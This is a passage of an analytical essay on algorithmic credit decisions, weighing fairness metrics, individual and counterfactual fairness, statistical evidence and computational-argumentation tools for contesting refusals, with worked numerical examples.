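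Cordasco and Véliz think that AI systems face a trade-off with the same structure. The invented lender's model wrongly refuses 100 of the 500 applicants who would repay. Suppose the lender replaced it with a points table that any applicant could check, and that the table approved as many defaulters as before but wrongly refused 130 good borrowers. Everyone would get a clear explanation, but 30 more good borrowers would go without a loan. Their interest in accuracy is as real as anyone's interest in an explanation.

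Cordasco and Véliz conclude that informed self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to detailed explanations, but they think legality, fairness or trust can sometimes require such explanations. Babic and Cohen (2024), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, would also rather face the trade-offs openly than rely on explainable AI. Wasserman Rozen (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, adds that a right to explanation could sometimes do more harm than good to the people it is meant to help.

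How much this matters for loans depends on whether those 30 people exist. Dowding and Taylor say that complex models do better in some applications but not always, and Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear inverse relationship between accuracy and explainability. If a table of points predicts repayment as well as the network does, the lender would lose no accuracy by using the table. Credit is also less open-ended than hiring a head of design, because the lender knows in advance what it is trying to predict, even though it has to discover which facts predict it. So the argument is probably strongest for jobs, promotions and university places, and an opponent could fairly ask a lender to measure the loss of accuracy before citing it.

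### The charge of a double standard

A bank manager who refused a loan 40 years ago might have given a vague reason or none, and the real reason might have been the applicant's accent. London asks why machines should have to meet a standard that doctors do not. Karlan and Kugelberg complain more broadly that supporters of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar choices in social and scientific policy. For example, a health authority that decides which age groups to vaccinate first does not write to everyone lower on the list to explain why.

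Vredenburgh can answer the charge of a double standard, since *The Right to Explanation* covers opaque human bureaucracies as well as algorithms. But this makes the proposal more demanding, because the right would apply to every bank manager and benefits office. That would require the overhaul of institutions that Taylor warns about.

Buijsman accepts that people explain their decisions imperfectly, but argues that their explanations are still useful because others can assess them. If a loan officer says that an applicant's work is irregular, a colleague who has seen the applicant's permanent contract can object. Buijsman thinks people probably developed the habit of giving reasons for important decisions because it improved those decisions.

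Pamuk gives three reasons for treating the cases differently, all about counterfactual explanations from the state. When officials make the decisions, a person can argue with them directly, and automation removes that chance. An algorithm's advice is also less likely to make sense to the person who has to follow it. Finally, when people change their lives to fit the algorithm's patterns, its predictions become more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. The first reason carries over best to the loan applicant, whose online form had no place for her permanent contract.

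The vaccination example also differs from a loan refusal. Health authorities usually publish their reasons, and they apply a rule to whole age groups without judging anybody's character or finances. The lender predicted how one woman would behave and refused her a loan because of it. The lender therefore seems to owe her a fuller explanation, whether a person or a machine made the prediction.

### Accurate systems and bad decisions

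Buijsman also challenges the outcome view with evidence about outcomes. In many high-stakes settings, a system only advises a person, who makes the final decision. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, participants who tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews without help were right 55.5% of the time. Those who saw the output of an 86% accurate system were right 53.9% of the time, because they kept their first answer in 72% of disagreements with the system. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 professional recruiters, those who used an 85% accurate system made worse choices and put less effort into the task than those who used a 75% accurate one.

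These findings show that an audit of the software alone can be misleading, but they are weaker evidence that explanations would help. Buijsman reports that common kinds of explanation, such as counterfactuals and lists of important features, have brought little or no improvement in experiments, though explanations designed for a particular task did better in a few studies. Someone who cares only about outcomes can answer that auditors should test the final decisions, whoever makes them. The experiments also don't apply to a lender whose system approves and refuses applicants by itself.

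Buijsman's argument about correcting mistakes does apply to that lender. An audit might find that the model refuses too many good borrowers in group B, but the lender still has to work out what to change. A complaint from someone who understands why the lender refused her could help locate the fault. Buijsman concedes that explanations may not lead to neat repairs, because developers can often do little except retrain a model on different data. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system still produces better results despite all these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against it.

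Buijsman proposes using the system for a different task. At one health insurer, software screens claims and automatically pays those with high scores. An employee examines the rest without seeing any AI advice, and pays many of them. Every customer whose claim is rejected can therefore speak to a person who made the decision and can explain it.

The invented lender could do the same by approving its 500 successful applicants automatically and sending the other 500 to loan officers. An officer could then at least consider the refused applicant's permanent contract. The lender would lose much of what it saved through automation, and the officers might have prejudices of their own. An auditor would need to check their decisions too, and could use Jung and colleagues' method, which they designed for people as well as machines.

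### What an audit would do for the refused applicant

Suppose an auditor compares the lender's decisions about people with the same chance of repaying, and finds that the model lowers its estimates for home care aides by five points for no good reason. If the lender only corrects the model, the applicant benefits only if she applies there again. If a regulator also makes the lender rerun its old refusals, her estimated chance of repaying rises from 58% to 63% and she gets the loan. She doesn't have to understand the model, find an adviser or even suspect that anything was wrong. The other aides the lender wrongly refused also get their loans, including those who would never have complained. None of the proposals that rely on individual disputes could easily do as much for so many people.

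But the auditor would probably miss the two inquiries that belong to a stranger, so they could count against her again when she next applies for credit.

The audit could also find that home care aides default more often than clerks with similar finances. The lender would then pass the outcome audit without having to answer her objection to the use of her occupation.

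## What a fairness score can establish about one person

Auditors usually report their findings as fairness scores. When a score is based on one of the common group metrics, a refused applicant can learn little from it about her own refusal.

### Two applicants trade places

The refused applicant belongs to group B and would have repaid. Suppose the lender approved another woman in group B who would also repay, and the two swapped decisions. Group B would still have 160 approved repayers and 40 refused ones, and no other count in the table would change. The system would still pass equalized odds, its selection ratio would still be 0.79, and its precision in group B would still be 73%. But one woman would have gained a loan and the other would have lost one. If the lender wronged one of them, nobody could tell which one from these scores.

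The argument applies to every measure that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call "oblivious" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, meaning one that depends only on the joint statistics of people's groups, their true outcomes and the system's predictions. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, those statistics amount to eight counts, and the swap changes none of them. The lender could have refused any 40 of the 200 good borrowers in group B and received the same scores. There are more than 10^42 ways to choose those 40. The lender might have drawn lots, refused 40 home care aides, or refused the 40 people whose files its software had mixed up with a stranger's.

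A metric that uses more information can partly avoid this problem. The method that Jung and colleagues applied to police stops accounts for each person's estimated risk, so the swap could change its result if the two women had different chances of repaying, but not if their chances were equal.

Hardt and colleagues also prove that oblivious tests can miss differences in how scores treat a whole group. They compare two scores. One combines an applicant's financial activity with a stand-in for her group, such as the languages her family speaks at home. The other is her wealth, which differs between groups but directly determines how likely she is to repay. Using the stand-in looks like profiling, while using wealth isn't obviously profiling. Yet they construct a case in which groups, outcomes and scores have the same joint distribution under both, so no oblivious test can distinguish them.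 The refused applicant therefore can't learn from a group score whether the lender treated her occupation as information about her finances or as a stand-in for group B.

### Why the same system passes and fails

The invented lender passed one test and failed two. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that explains why at least one failure was unavoidable:

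FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For loans, p is the share of a group that would repay, and PPV is the share of approved applicants who would repay. The lender refuses a share FNR of the applicants who would repay and approves a share FPR of those who would default.

The equation follows from counting. Out of N applicants, pN would repay, and the lender approves (1 − FNR) × pN of those. By the definition of precision, it also approves (1 − PPV)/PPV defaulters for each repayer it approves. Multiplying these gives the number of approved defaulters. Dividing that by the number of would-be defaulters, (1 − p)N, gives the FPR. The loan figures fit:

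| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 300/200 = 1.5 | 200/300 = 0.667 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 40/240 = 0.167 | 60/160 = 0.375 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| FPR (the product) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Suppose the lender tries to raise its precision in group B to group A's 86%. If it still approves 160 good borrowers in group B, it can approve only about 27 defaulters. Its FPR in group B then falls to 9%, against 20% in group A, so it fails equalized odds. If it instead keeps approving 60 defaulters, it needs to approve 360 good borrowers, but group B has only 200. The lender can't satisfy both equal precision and equalized odds unless the groups repay at the same rate or it never approves a defaulter.

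Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan prove a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Calibration generally conflicts with giving borrowers who repay the same average score in each group and doing the same for borrowers who default. Even approximate versions of these conditions can all hold only when the groups' default rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. The conflict does depend on which exact conditions a test requires. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (2024), Nielsen and Stewart propose a weaker condition, related to calibration, that is compatible with equalized odds.

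The best-known dispute over a fairness score was about this choice. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova shows that both could be right. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

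An organization that knows these rates can often predict which tests its system will pass, so a pass partly reflects someone's earlier choice of metric. The refused applicant would need to know who chose that metric and why, but cannot learn this from the score.

### Smaller and smaller groups

An auditor could make the test more sensitive by checking smaller groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population divided evenly by race and sex, and a system that approves only Black men and white women. The system approves half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes statistical parity for both, but it refuses every Black woman and every white man. Kearns, Neel and colleagues found similar, if less extreme, violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)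 describes later experiments in which common techniques for making systems fair often satisfied the broad tests while treating subgroups defined by more than one trait very unequally.

No imperfect system can have equal error rates for every possible subgroup, because one subgroup consists of exactly the people it got wrong. In the loan example, the 40 good borrowers refused in group B form a subgroup with an error rate of 100%.

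Kearns and colleagues therefore define the subgroups in advance, by rules about protected attributes, and multiply each subgroup's gap by its share of the population. This weighting keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating the test, but it also limits how well the test can protect small numbers of people. Suppose a lender approves half of its 1,000 applicants and the test allows a weighted gap of up to 0.01. If the lender refused all 20 members of some subgroup, the gap would be 0.5 and the subgroup's share 0.02, giving a weighted gap of 0.01. The lender would still pass, and its treatment of a subgroup of one could never make it fail.

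Kearns and colleagues also prove that when there are many subgroups, finding the worst-treated one is computationally hard in the worst case. In practice, ordinary machine-learning methods can often find it, and Kearns and colleagues used such methods to audit and train systems on a data set with 18 protected attributes. Such an audit could well reveal that a lender treats immigrant women over 50 badly, but it could not show which of those women should have had a loan, because swapping the decisions for two of them could leave the audit's result unchanged.

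### Treating similar people similarly

Some fairness tests compare individuals. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed the most influential one in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They argued that statistical parity allows blatant unfairness to individuals. For example, an employer could interview the right number of minority candidates but deliberately pick unqualified ones, then cite their failure as a reason to discriminate in future.

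"Fairness Through Awareness" requires a system to treat similar people similarly. The difference in how it treats two people, x and y, must be no larger than the difference between them, or D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y). Here d(x, y) measures how much the two people differ in ways relevant to the task. M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart those probabilities are.

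This condition can rule out a fixed approval threshold. Suppose a regulator defines the distance between two applicants as ten times the difference in their chances of repaying, up to a maximum of 1. The refused applicant, at 58%, and someone at 61% are then 0.3 apart, so their chances of approval may differ by at most 30 percentage points. The lender's 60% threshold exceeds this limit, because under it the first is always refused and the second always approved. The lender could comply by holding a lottery in which the chance of approval rises steadily from zero for applicants with a 55% chance of repaying to 100% for those with a 65% chance. The refused applicant would then have a 30% chance of a loan. She could still be refused while someone with an identical file was approved, and the lottery would still satisfy the condition.

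Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, raises four objections to individual fairness. A system that refuses everybody treats similar people similarly, but qualified people can still complain. Dwork and colleagues would also have the system minimize the decision-maker's losses. That would usually stop a lender from refusing everybody, but only because doing so is unprofitable.

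Another objection is that the distances may reflect prejudice. Researchers have tried to learn them by asking people to judge who is similar to whom, but if those people share a prejudice, asking more people won't remove it.

Fleisher also argues that some values have no common scale. In one example, an admissions committee can't decide between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science prizes. If Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, the committee may reasonably remain undecided between her and Bridget, even though it prefers the new Claire to the old one. Numerical distances from an ideal student can't represent this, because Bridget would have to be as far from the ideal as both versions of Claire, which are at different distances. This is a serious problem for universities but probably a smaller one for lenders, who mostly care about repayment.

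For the refused applicant, the most important objection is that somebody must make moral judgments before measuring any distance. Fleisher describes one university that favors white applicants because its racist environment makes them more likely to succeed, and another that adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset unequal access to preparation. Either could define distance so that its own system passes the similarity test. Naudts and Vedder, in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, trace the point to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that "treat like cases alike" needs a further standard for deciding which cases are alike. The applicant says that a home care aide with a permanent contract is like an office clerk with the same pay, and the lender disagrees. A similarity test can show that the lender applied its own view consistently, but not that the view is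 right.

### Changing the group and nothing else

Another way to test one decision is to ask whether it would have been different if the person had belonged to another group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes a fair loan process as one that would reach the same decision if the applicant's race or gender were different, "provided all other attributes remain constant".

Holding everything else fixed can make the test worthless if a model uses a stand-in for the group. Suppose the model ignores group membership but takes five points off everyone in a zip code where nine in ten residents belong to group B. If a tester changes only the group of an applicant there from B to A, her estimate stays at 58% and the test returns "fair". The lender would have approved her if the tester had also changed her zip code to a typical group A one. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola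 and Sheppard, 2026) raises the related objection that, where housing is segregated, changing race but not zip code can produce a person who hardly exists in the real population.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) offers a better version of the test, but it requires a causal model of how group membership affects everything else. The tester infers a person's hidden background traits from her data, changes her group in the model, and recalculates whatever depends on group, including her zip code. The prediction should stay the same after these changes.

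"Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge members of that race, even if it doesn't use race to set prices. In a simple linear model, the insurer can fix this by including race in the calculation, which lets it separate out the part of the preference for red cars that comes from aggression, so leaving race out makes its prices less fair.

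*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes a more practical test. The auditor divides a candidate's features into merits and proxies, resets her protected attributes and all their close proxies to the values of a privileged group, and leaves her merits unchanged. If the system rejected her but would advance her with these changes, the auditor flags the decision as harmful. This test would detect bias that enters through a zip code, and unlike any group metric, it produces a result about one person.

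But somebody has to decide which features are merits. When the loan applicant used a checking tool to change her occupation from home care aide to office clerk, the system approved her. The test will flag her refusal if occupation counts as a proxy, but if it counts as a merit, the tester leaves it unchanged and the refusal looks fair. Popoola and Sheppard would exclude some occupations with unbalanced membership from the list of legitimate financial features, which would support her case, but a lender could use a different list.

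Popoola and Sheppard's method compares each person with a real member of the other group who has similar finances and the same outcome. It then checks whether the model gave the same features the same weight for both people. A lender might approve a man for his credit score and income, and a similar woman for her employment history and collateral. Standard metrics would show no problem because both were approved. The method is harder to use for refused applicants, since nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

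The same difficulty is deeper in the causal version. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that a tester must choose which imaginary worlds to consider. If the applicant had grown up in group A, she might have had a different school, a different job and more savings. The more of these the tester changes, the less the result has to do with her actual refusal. Kusner and colleagues accept that if discrimination makes members of a group more likely to default, even a perfect prediction of default isn't counterfactually fair to them. The lender would reply that it didn't cause the discrimination and can't lend on the finances people would have had without it.

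### From many cases to one

A good enough group score might still make it reasonable to believe that the lender treated this applicant correctly, but how reasonable depends on which probability we use for her. As a refused member of group B, she has a 14% chance of being a good borrower (40 of 280). A refused member of group A has a 27% chance (60 of 220), although the two groups have identical error rates. But the lender itself estimated her chance of repaying at 58%, and by that estimate she is more likely than not to repay.

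A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates alone don't determine which one applies to her. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) shows that it also affects calibration, which supporters often defend by saying that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for everyone. In Hu's example, a 20-year-old white woman named Emily has a risk score of 8, which is supposed to mean an 80% chance of some outcome. Among people with that score, the rate is 80% for white people and for 20-year-olds, but 67.5% for women and 70% for 20-year-old white women. The tool is calibrated by race and by age, but this does not settle what Emily's 8 means, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group she belongs to.

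Even an agreed number may not be the right kind of evidence. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published a puzzle in 1977 in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 have paid. The organizers sue one spectator, and their only evidence is that 501 people sneaked in. That makes it more likely than not that he sneaked in, which meets the usual standard of proof in a civil case. Yet most people think he should not lose, and many feel the same if 990 sneaked in.

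David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If a court relies on an eyewitness who saw the spectator climb the fence, its belief is sensitive, because the witness would probably not have reported this if the spectator had paid. A belief based on the attendance figures alone is not sensitive, because the figures would be the same whether he paid or not. They argue that courts should care about sensitivity mainly because of incentives. If a court would hold the spectator liable on the figures alone, he has no reason to buy a ticket.

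The swap argument shows that group scores have the same weakness. If the lender had wronged one woman instead of the other, its scores would have been the same. If it had wronged one more person by mixing up her file, its rate of wrongly refusing good borrowers in group B would have risen from 20% to 20.5%. A lender that could answer every complaint by citing its average would also have little reason to check individual files.

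The legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended statistical evidence in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), arguing that evidence about individuals also rests on generalizations. A court believes an eyewitness who was close by in good light because such witnesses are usually right. The loan applicant's permanent contract helps her case only because people with such contracts tend to keep their income. Lenders could hardly lend at all if they could not rely on what is usually true. Schauer still objected to some accurate generalizations that use race or sex.

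This argument defends predicting repayment from statistics better than it defends using a fairness score to answer a complaint. Suppose a much better system refuses only 2% of good borrowers and approves only 2% of defaulters in each group. In group B it would refuse 4 good borrowers and 294 defaulters. An outsider who knew only that it had refused a woman in group B could reasonably be almost 99% confident that she would have defaulted. But if she then showed that two inquiries in her file belonged to someone else, the outsider should stop relying on the average and look at the file, because a low error rate does not justify refusing to examine a case.

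### Coins and people

A lender can pass a group test and still wrong someone. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a system can also fail nearly every group test without treating anyone unfairly because of their group.

In Hedden's example, each person receives a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. Each coin has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It pays no attention to the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply:

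| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of heads on the labels | 0.75 for 12 people, 0.125 for 8 | 0.6 for 10 people, 0.4 for 10 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predictions of heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions among coins that land tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions among coins that land heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Correct predictions among predictions of heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

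The algorithm fails statistical parity, equalized odds and equal precision, even though the same number of coins land heads in both rooms. Hedden considers eleven criteria and rejects all except calibration. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have closer to even odds of landing heads, which makes them harder to predict. A lender may likewise make more mistakes about a group whose members have short credit histories.

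*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) accepts that the argument is valid but denies that it applies to most real systems. In her summary of the paper, Hertweck (2023) explains that a coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could confirm it by tossing the coin a thousand times. A lender can't give the same woman a thousand loans, so it judges her by what other people did. If it is allowed to do that at all, she can ask that it do so fairly. Group criteria might still be necessary for predictions of that kind.

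The reply is right about what makes lending different, but Hedden has a second version of the example that partly answers it. In this version, any perfectly calibrated algorithm predicts loan defaults for borrowers who have been randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, yet nobody suffers because of their room. This version doesn't require anyone to have learned the probabilities from one person's past, but it does require perfect calibration for each individual, which no lender can verify. Its groups also have no influence on people's lives, whereas race and sex affect where people live, what they earn and what lenders have recorded about them. Hedden acknowledges this difference and accepts that failing a group test may be "prima facie evidence" of unfairness. The example still shows that a failure needs an explanation before anyone can call it a wrong.

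### What a score can support

A score can be strong evidence of a pattern. If approval had nothing to do with group membership, a gap as wide as 56% to 44% among the lender's 1,000 applicants would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 times. The lender can't dismiss the gap as bad luck, but in this example it can explain it by the difference in repayment rates. The applicant can then ask what caused that difference and whether the repayment records are reliable.

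Scores are also useful for checking an organization's claims about itself. If a lender advertises that it approves two groups equally often, anyone who has its decisions and knows which group each applicant belongs to can test the claim. A claim about equal error rates is harder to check, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid.

Finally, a score can give a person some reason to suspect bias. Suppose an audit estimated that the lender refused 60 of the 200 good borrowers in group B, or 30%, against 20% in group A. If group A's rate shows what would have happened without bias, then bias caused about 20 of those 60 refusals. Including the 240 people who would have defaulted, the lender refused 300 people in group B. Each of them would then have about a one in fifteen chance of being a good borrower who was refused because of bias.

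That isn't enough to overturn any one refusal, but it could well justify a review under Huang and Grote's lower standard. The score wouldn't show which 20 people to look for, so the lender would have to reopen all 300 files. In one of them, a careful reviewer might notice two credit inquiries in a stranger's name.

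## Whether a system can justify a decision and not merely persuade

Once a lender reopens a file, somebody has to weigh the applicant's reasons against the lender's. Several research groups want software to do part of this work. It would record both sides' arguments, calculate which ones withstand counterarguments, and help correct the decision if the lender's reasons fail.

Such a system might only become good at making people give up. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, call an algorithm justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct. This is a stricter test than the reasoned agreement that Tajouri and colleagues ask for. Nobody can understand why a wrong decision is correct, but people can be persuaded that it is, and to them this may feel the same as understanding.

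### A dispute in numbers

The main technical proposal is computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. In the numerical versions, each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1, and a rule calculates its final strength from the arguments for and against it.

A common rule is DF-QuAD, which Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, set out in two steps. The first step combines the strengths of the attackers (a) and supporters (s) into a balance, E:

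E = ∏(1 − a) − ∏(1 − s)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying the terms together, and the product is 1 if there are no terms. The second step moves the starting strength, b, toward 1 if the balance is positive and toward 0 if it is negative:

final strength = b + (1 − b) × E, if E is 0 or more

final strength = b + b × E, if E is below 0

Suppose a lender refuses a man a loan because of his debts. The claim "the refusal is justified" starts with a strength of 0.5. The argument "his debt is high" has a strength of 0.6 and supports the claim. E is then 1 − 0.4, or 0.6, and the claim's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80.

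The man answers with proof that he has repaid a large loan still listed in his file. The proof has a strength of 0.8 and attacks the argument about his debt. For that argument, E is 0.2 − 1, or −0.8, so its strength falls from 0.6 to 0.12. The claim now has very little support, so its strength falls to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.56.

He has almost completely rebutted the lender's only reason, yet the refusal still scores above 0.5. Even a perfect proof against that reason, with a strength of 1, would only return the score to 0.5. To push it lower, he needs an argument against the refusal itself. If he adds "I have a permanent job" as a direct attack with a strength of 0.7, E becomes 0.3 − 0.88, or −0.58, and the refusal's score drops to 0.21.

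Someone must also decide how strong the claim has to be for the refusal to stand. The dispute therefore ends with a number and a threshold, much as a fairness test does, but here the man can see every step that led to the number and object to any of them.

### What there is to argue about

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, by Leofante and colleagues, lists what a dispute with a system requires. The system needs methods for explaining its decisions and providing redress. The challenger, who may be a person or another AI system, needs a way to generate grounds for the challenge. The two sides also need a way to exchange arguments.

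One example is a lender whose model follows three rules. People who have a job and have taken no career breaks count as continuously employed. Anyone continuously employed gets the loan, and nobody else does. A refused applicant could challenge the result, the reasoning behind it, or the model as a whole. If she learns only that her career breaks counted against her, she might show that her employer encouraged her to take them for training. If she sees the rules, and her breaks were for parental leave, she can object that the lender's definition of continuous employment penalizes parents. The lender could then add an exception to the rule, which would help other parents too.

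Leofante and colleagues think that a list of important features or a counterfactual explanation cannot always provide grounds for a decision, because neither reveals the model's reasoning. They also want explanations to be faithful to how the model works, which is easy to guarantee for a system of three written rules but very hard for a large neural network.

The ground generator is the least developed part of the proposal. Leofante and colleagues assume that the challenger has one, and in their example the ground is evidence the applicant happens to have. An ordinary chatbot could probably now draft a list of possible grounds from a refusal letter, but it could not determine which were true.

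They also set aside challenges to the data about a person, calling this case trivial because correcting the data does not require changing the model. The fix may be technically trivial, but the stranger's inquiries in her file are probably the home care aide's clearest complaint. They acknowledge that they have yet to provide evidence for their main claim, and that disputes with modern AI systems would need much larger argument-solving programs.

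### Who sets the starting strengths

The man's claim started at 0.5 because somebody chose that value. The table shows the effect of other starting values when the facts and arguments stay the same.

| Starting strength of "the refusal is justified" | After the lender's reason | After the proof of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

If the refusal stands whenever the claim's final strength is above 0.5, the man wins in the first row and loses in the other two. The starting strength sets the burden of proof. At 0, the lender has to make its case, while at 0.9 the applicant has to overcome a strong presumption that the lender was right. A lender that picks this number could settle most disputes in its own favor in advance.

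It could also gain by listing more reasons. Under DF-QuAD, ten weak reasons with a strength of 0.2 each give a combined support of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89, more than a single strong reason at 0.8. A lender might cite an applicant's occupation, her irregular hours and her unpredictable income as three separate reasons, although they describe nearly the same fact. A human judge would probably notice the repetition, but the formula cannot correct for it.

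Numerical strengths are easier to defend for facts than for norms. A bank statement is more reliable than somebody's memory, and a researcher could estimate how often each is wrong. But nobody can measure whether a duty to keep borrowers out of arrears supports a refusal with a strength of 0.4 or 0.7.

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2025), Freedman and colleagues instead had a language model write arguments for and against factual claims and assign their strengths. A person who disagrees can change a strength or add an argument. If a lender used this method to defend its refusals, the model would largely decide the dispute, and the applicant would have to persuade someone that the strengths it assigned were wrong.

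### Bias measurements as arguments

Measurements can supply some of the numbers. *Argumentative Debates for Transparent Bias Detection* (Ayoobi, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) starts with one person and finds the people most similar to her. Suppose that among the 100 applicants most like the home care aide, the lender approved 60% of those in group A and 45% of those in group B. The first rate supports the claim that group B is at a disadvantage here, and the second attacks it. The claim starts with a strength of 0, and DF-QuAD raises it to 0.15, the gap between the two rates.

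Three other arguments can weaken the claim. The sample may be too small, whoever chose it may have left out people who belonged in it, or nearly everyone in it may come from the same group. The method then repeats the comparison with samples of different sizes and combines the results into an overall claim of bias. This overall claim also starts at 0, because Ayoobi and colleagues borrow the legal principle that the accused gets the benefit of the doubt. The accused here is the system, so the person who suspects it of bias has the burden of proof.

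They first tested the method on income data, using three deliberately biased models. The first rejected every woman, the second rejected every Black woman, and the third was biased against women only when it already treated similar women worse than similar men. With 100 similar people in each comparison, the method gave the right answer every time. An earlier argument-based method did equally well on the first model and was 74% accurate on the third, but it failed completely on the second because it examines one trait at a time.

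They then applied both methods to 1,000 people from the COMPAS data on reoffending. For a simple model trained on these data, the new method found bias against African Americans in 77 cases and the earlier one in 2. When ChatGPT-4o made the predictions, the counts were 129 and 0. The new method is more sensitive, but nobody knows how many of these cases were truly biased, so the counts can't show that it is more accurate.

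The larger limitation is that all three arguments that can weaken the claim concern the quality of the sample. The lender and the aide have no way to argue about whether the lender had a good reason for the gap. Kolářová and Schmude see a similar omission in research on explainable AI, which has mostly described how models process data and neglected the models' purpose.

In a sample dialogue, one side replies to the claim of bias by pointing out that some of the African Americans among the 100 people do get parole, which hardly answers a claim about rates. Designers could add arguments about the lender's reasons, but someone would have to give those arguments starting strengths too. Ayoobi and colleagues leave real debates with users, and studies of how people respond, to future work.

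### Working back from the result

Yin and colleagues start with the result a person wants. In their networks, every link between two arguments has a weight between 0 and 1 for how relevant one argument is to the other. DF-QuAD multiplies each argument's strength by the weight of its link. In their example, a system rates a film at 0.827 and a user thinks it deserves 0.3. The method changes each weight very slightly and records how the rating changes. It then adjusts all the weights to bring the rating closer to 0.3, and repeats the process until the rating is within 0.01 of that target.

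The man with the repaid loan could have used this before he found his proof. To bring the claim down from 0.80 to 0.65, the lender would have to halve the weight of his debt, since 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.65. He could then argue for that specific change. He would also learn that no choice of weights can bring the claim below 0.5, because nothing attacks it directly. Yin and colleagues prove how to find a claim's highest and lowest possible strengths, and that the claim can reach every value in between.

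They tested the method on random networks of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 networks of each size, and set the target halfway between the highest and lowest reachable strengths. The method reached the target every time, occasionally after a restart, and took less than 1.5 seconds on average. They also tried denser networks built like small neural networks, with up to 65 arguments and 904 links. The method reached the target on all of these too, in an average of 12.5 seconds or less. These are good results for a search method, but none of the networks represented a real dispute, and no users took part.

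A film rating is supposed to reflect the user's taste, so wanting a different rating is reason enough to change it, but wanting a loan is not a reason to get one. The lender could also use the method in its own interest. After the man's proof has reduced the claim to 0.56, a lender that wanted 0.75 could get it by giving the proof a weight of 0.21. The network would then show a neat chain of reasoning for the refusal, even though the lender had chosen the weight to fit the result.

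### Norms from outside the system

Henin and Le Métayer's Algocate offers some protection against this. In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), they require a justification to cite a norm that is independent of the system and evidence that the norm applies to the case. A lender therefore can't justify its model's output by citing the model. It might cite a legal limit on debt as the norm, and the man's debts and income as the evidence. He could then use his proof of repayment to challenge the evidence, without anyone having to decide whether that proof is worth 0.8.

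The drawback is that somebody must write down every relevant norm in advance, in a form that software can apply, and rank the arguments that rest on them. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a bank that defends a refusal with its responsible lending policy, while the applicant might argue that a norm of fair lending overrides that policy. If the bank has already ranked its policy higher, the software will reject her argument, even though she objects to that ranking. If nobody has ranked the two, the software can't resolve the conflict. Many laws also contain words such as "reasonable", whose meaning courts work out case by case.

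So Algocate, like a compliance contract, is best suited to disputes about facts, such as the stranger's inquiries. It would help the aide much less in challenging the rule on her occupation.

### Choosing a convenient explanation

A lender can choose what to tell people even without manipulating any numbers. The philosophers Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call this danger explanation hacking in *Explanation Hacking* (2024). The name recalls p-hacking, in which a scientist tries different analyses until one gives a publishable result. For example, Huang and Grote's employer can pick a true counterfactual that doesn't point to discrimination. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh are particularly concerned about explanations meant for recourse, and think that explanations should aim at understanding instead.

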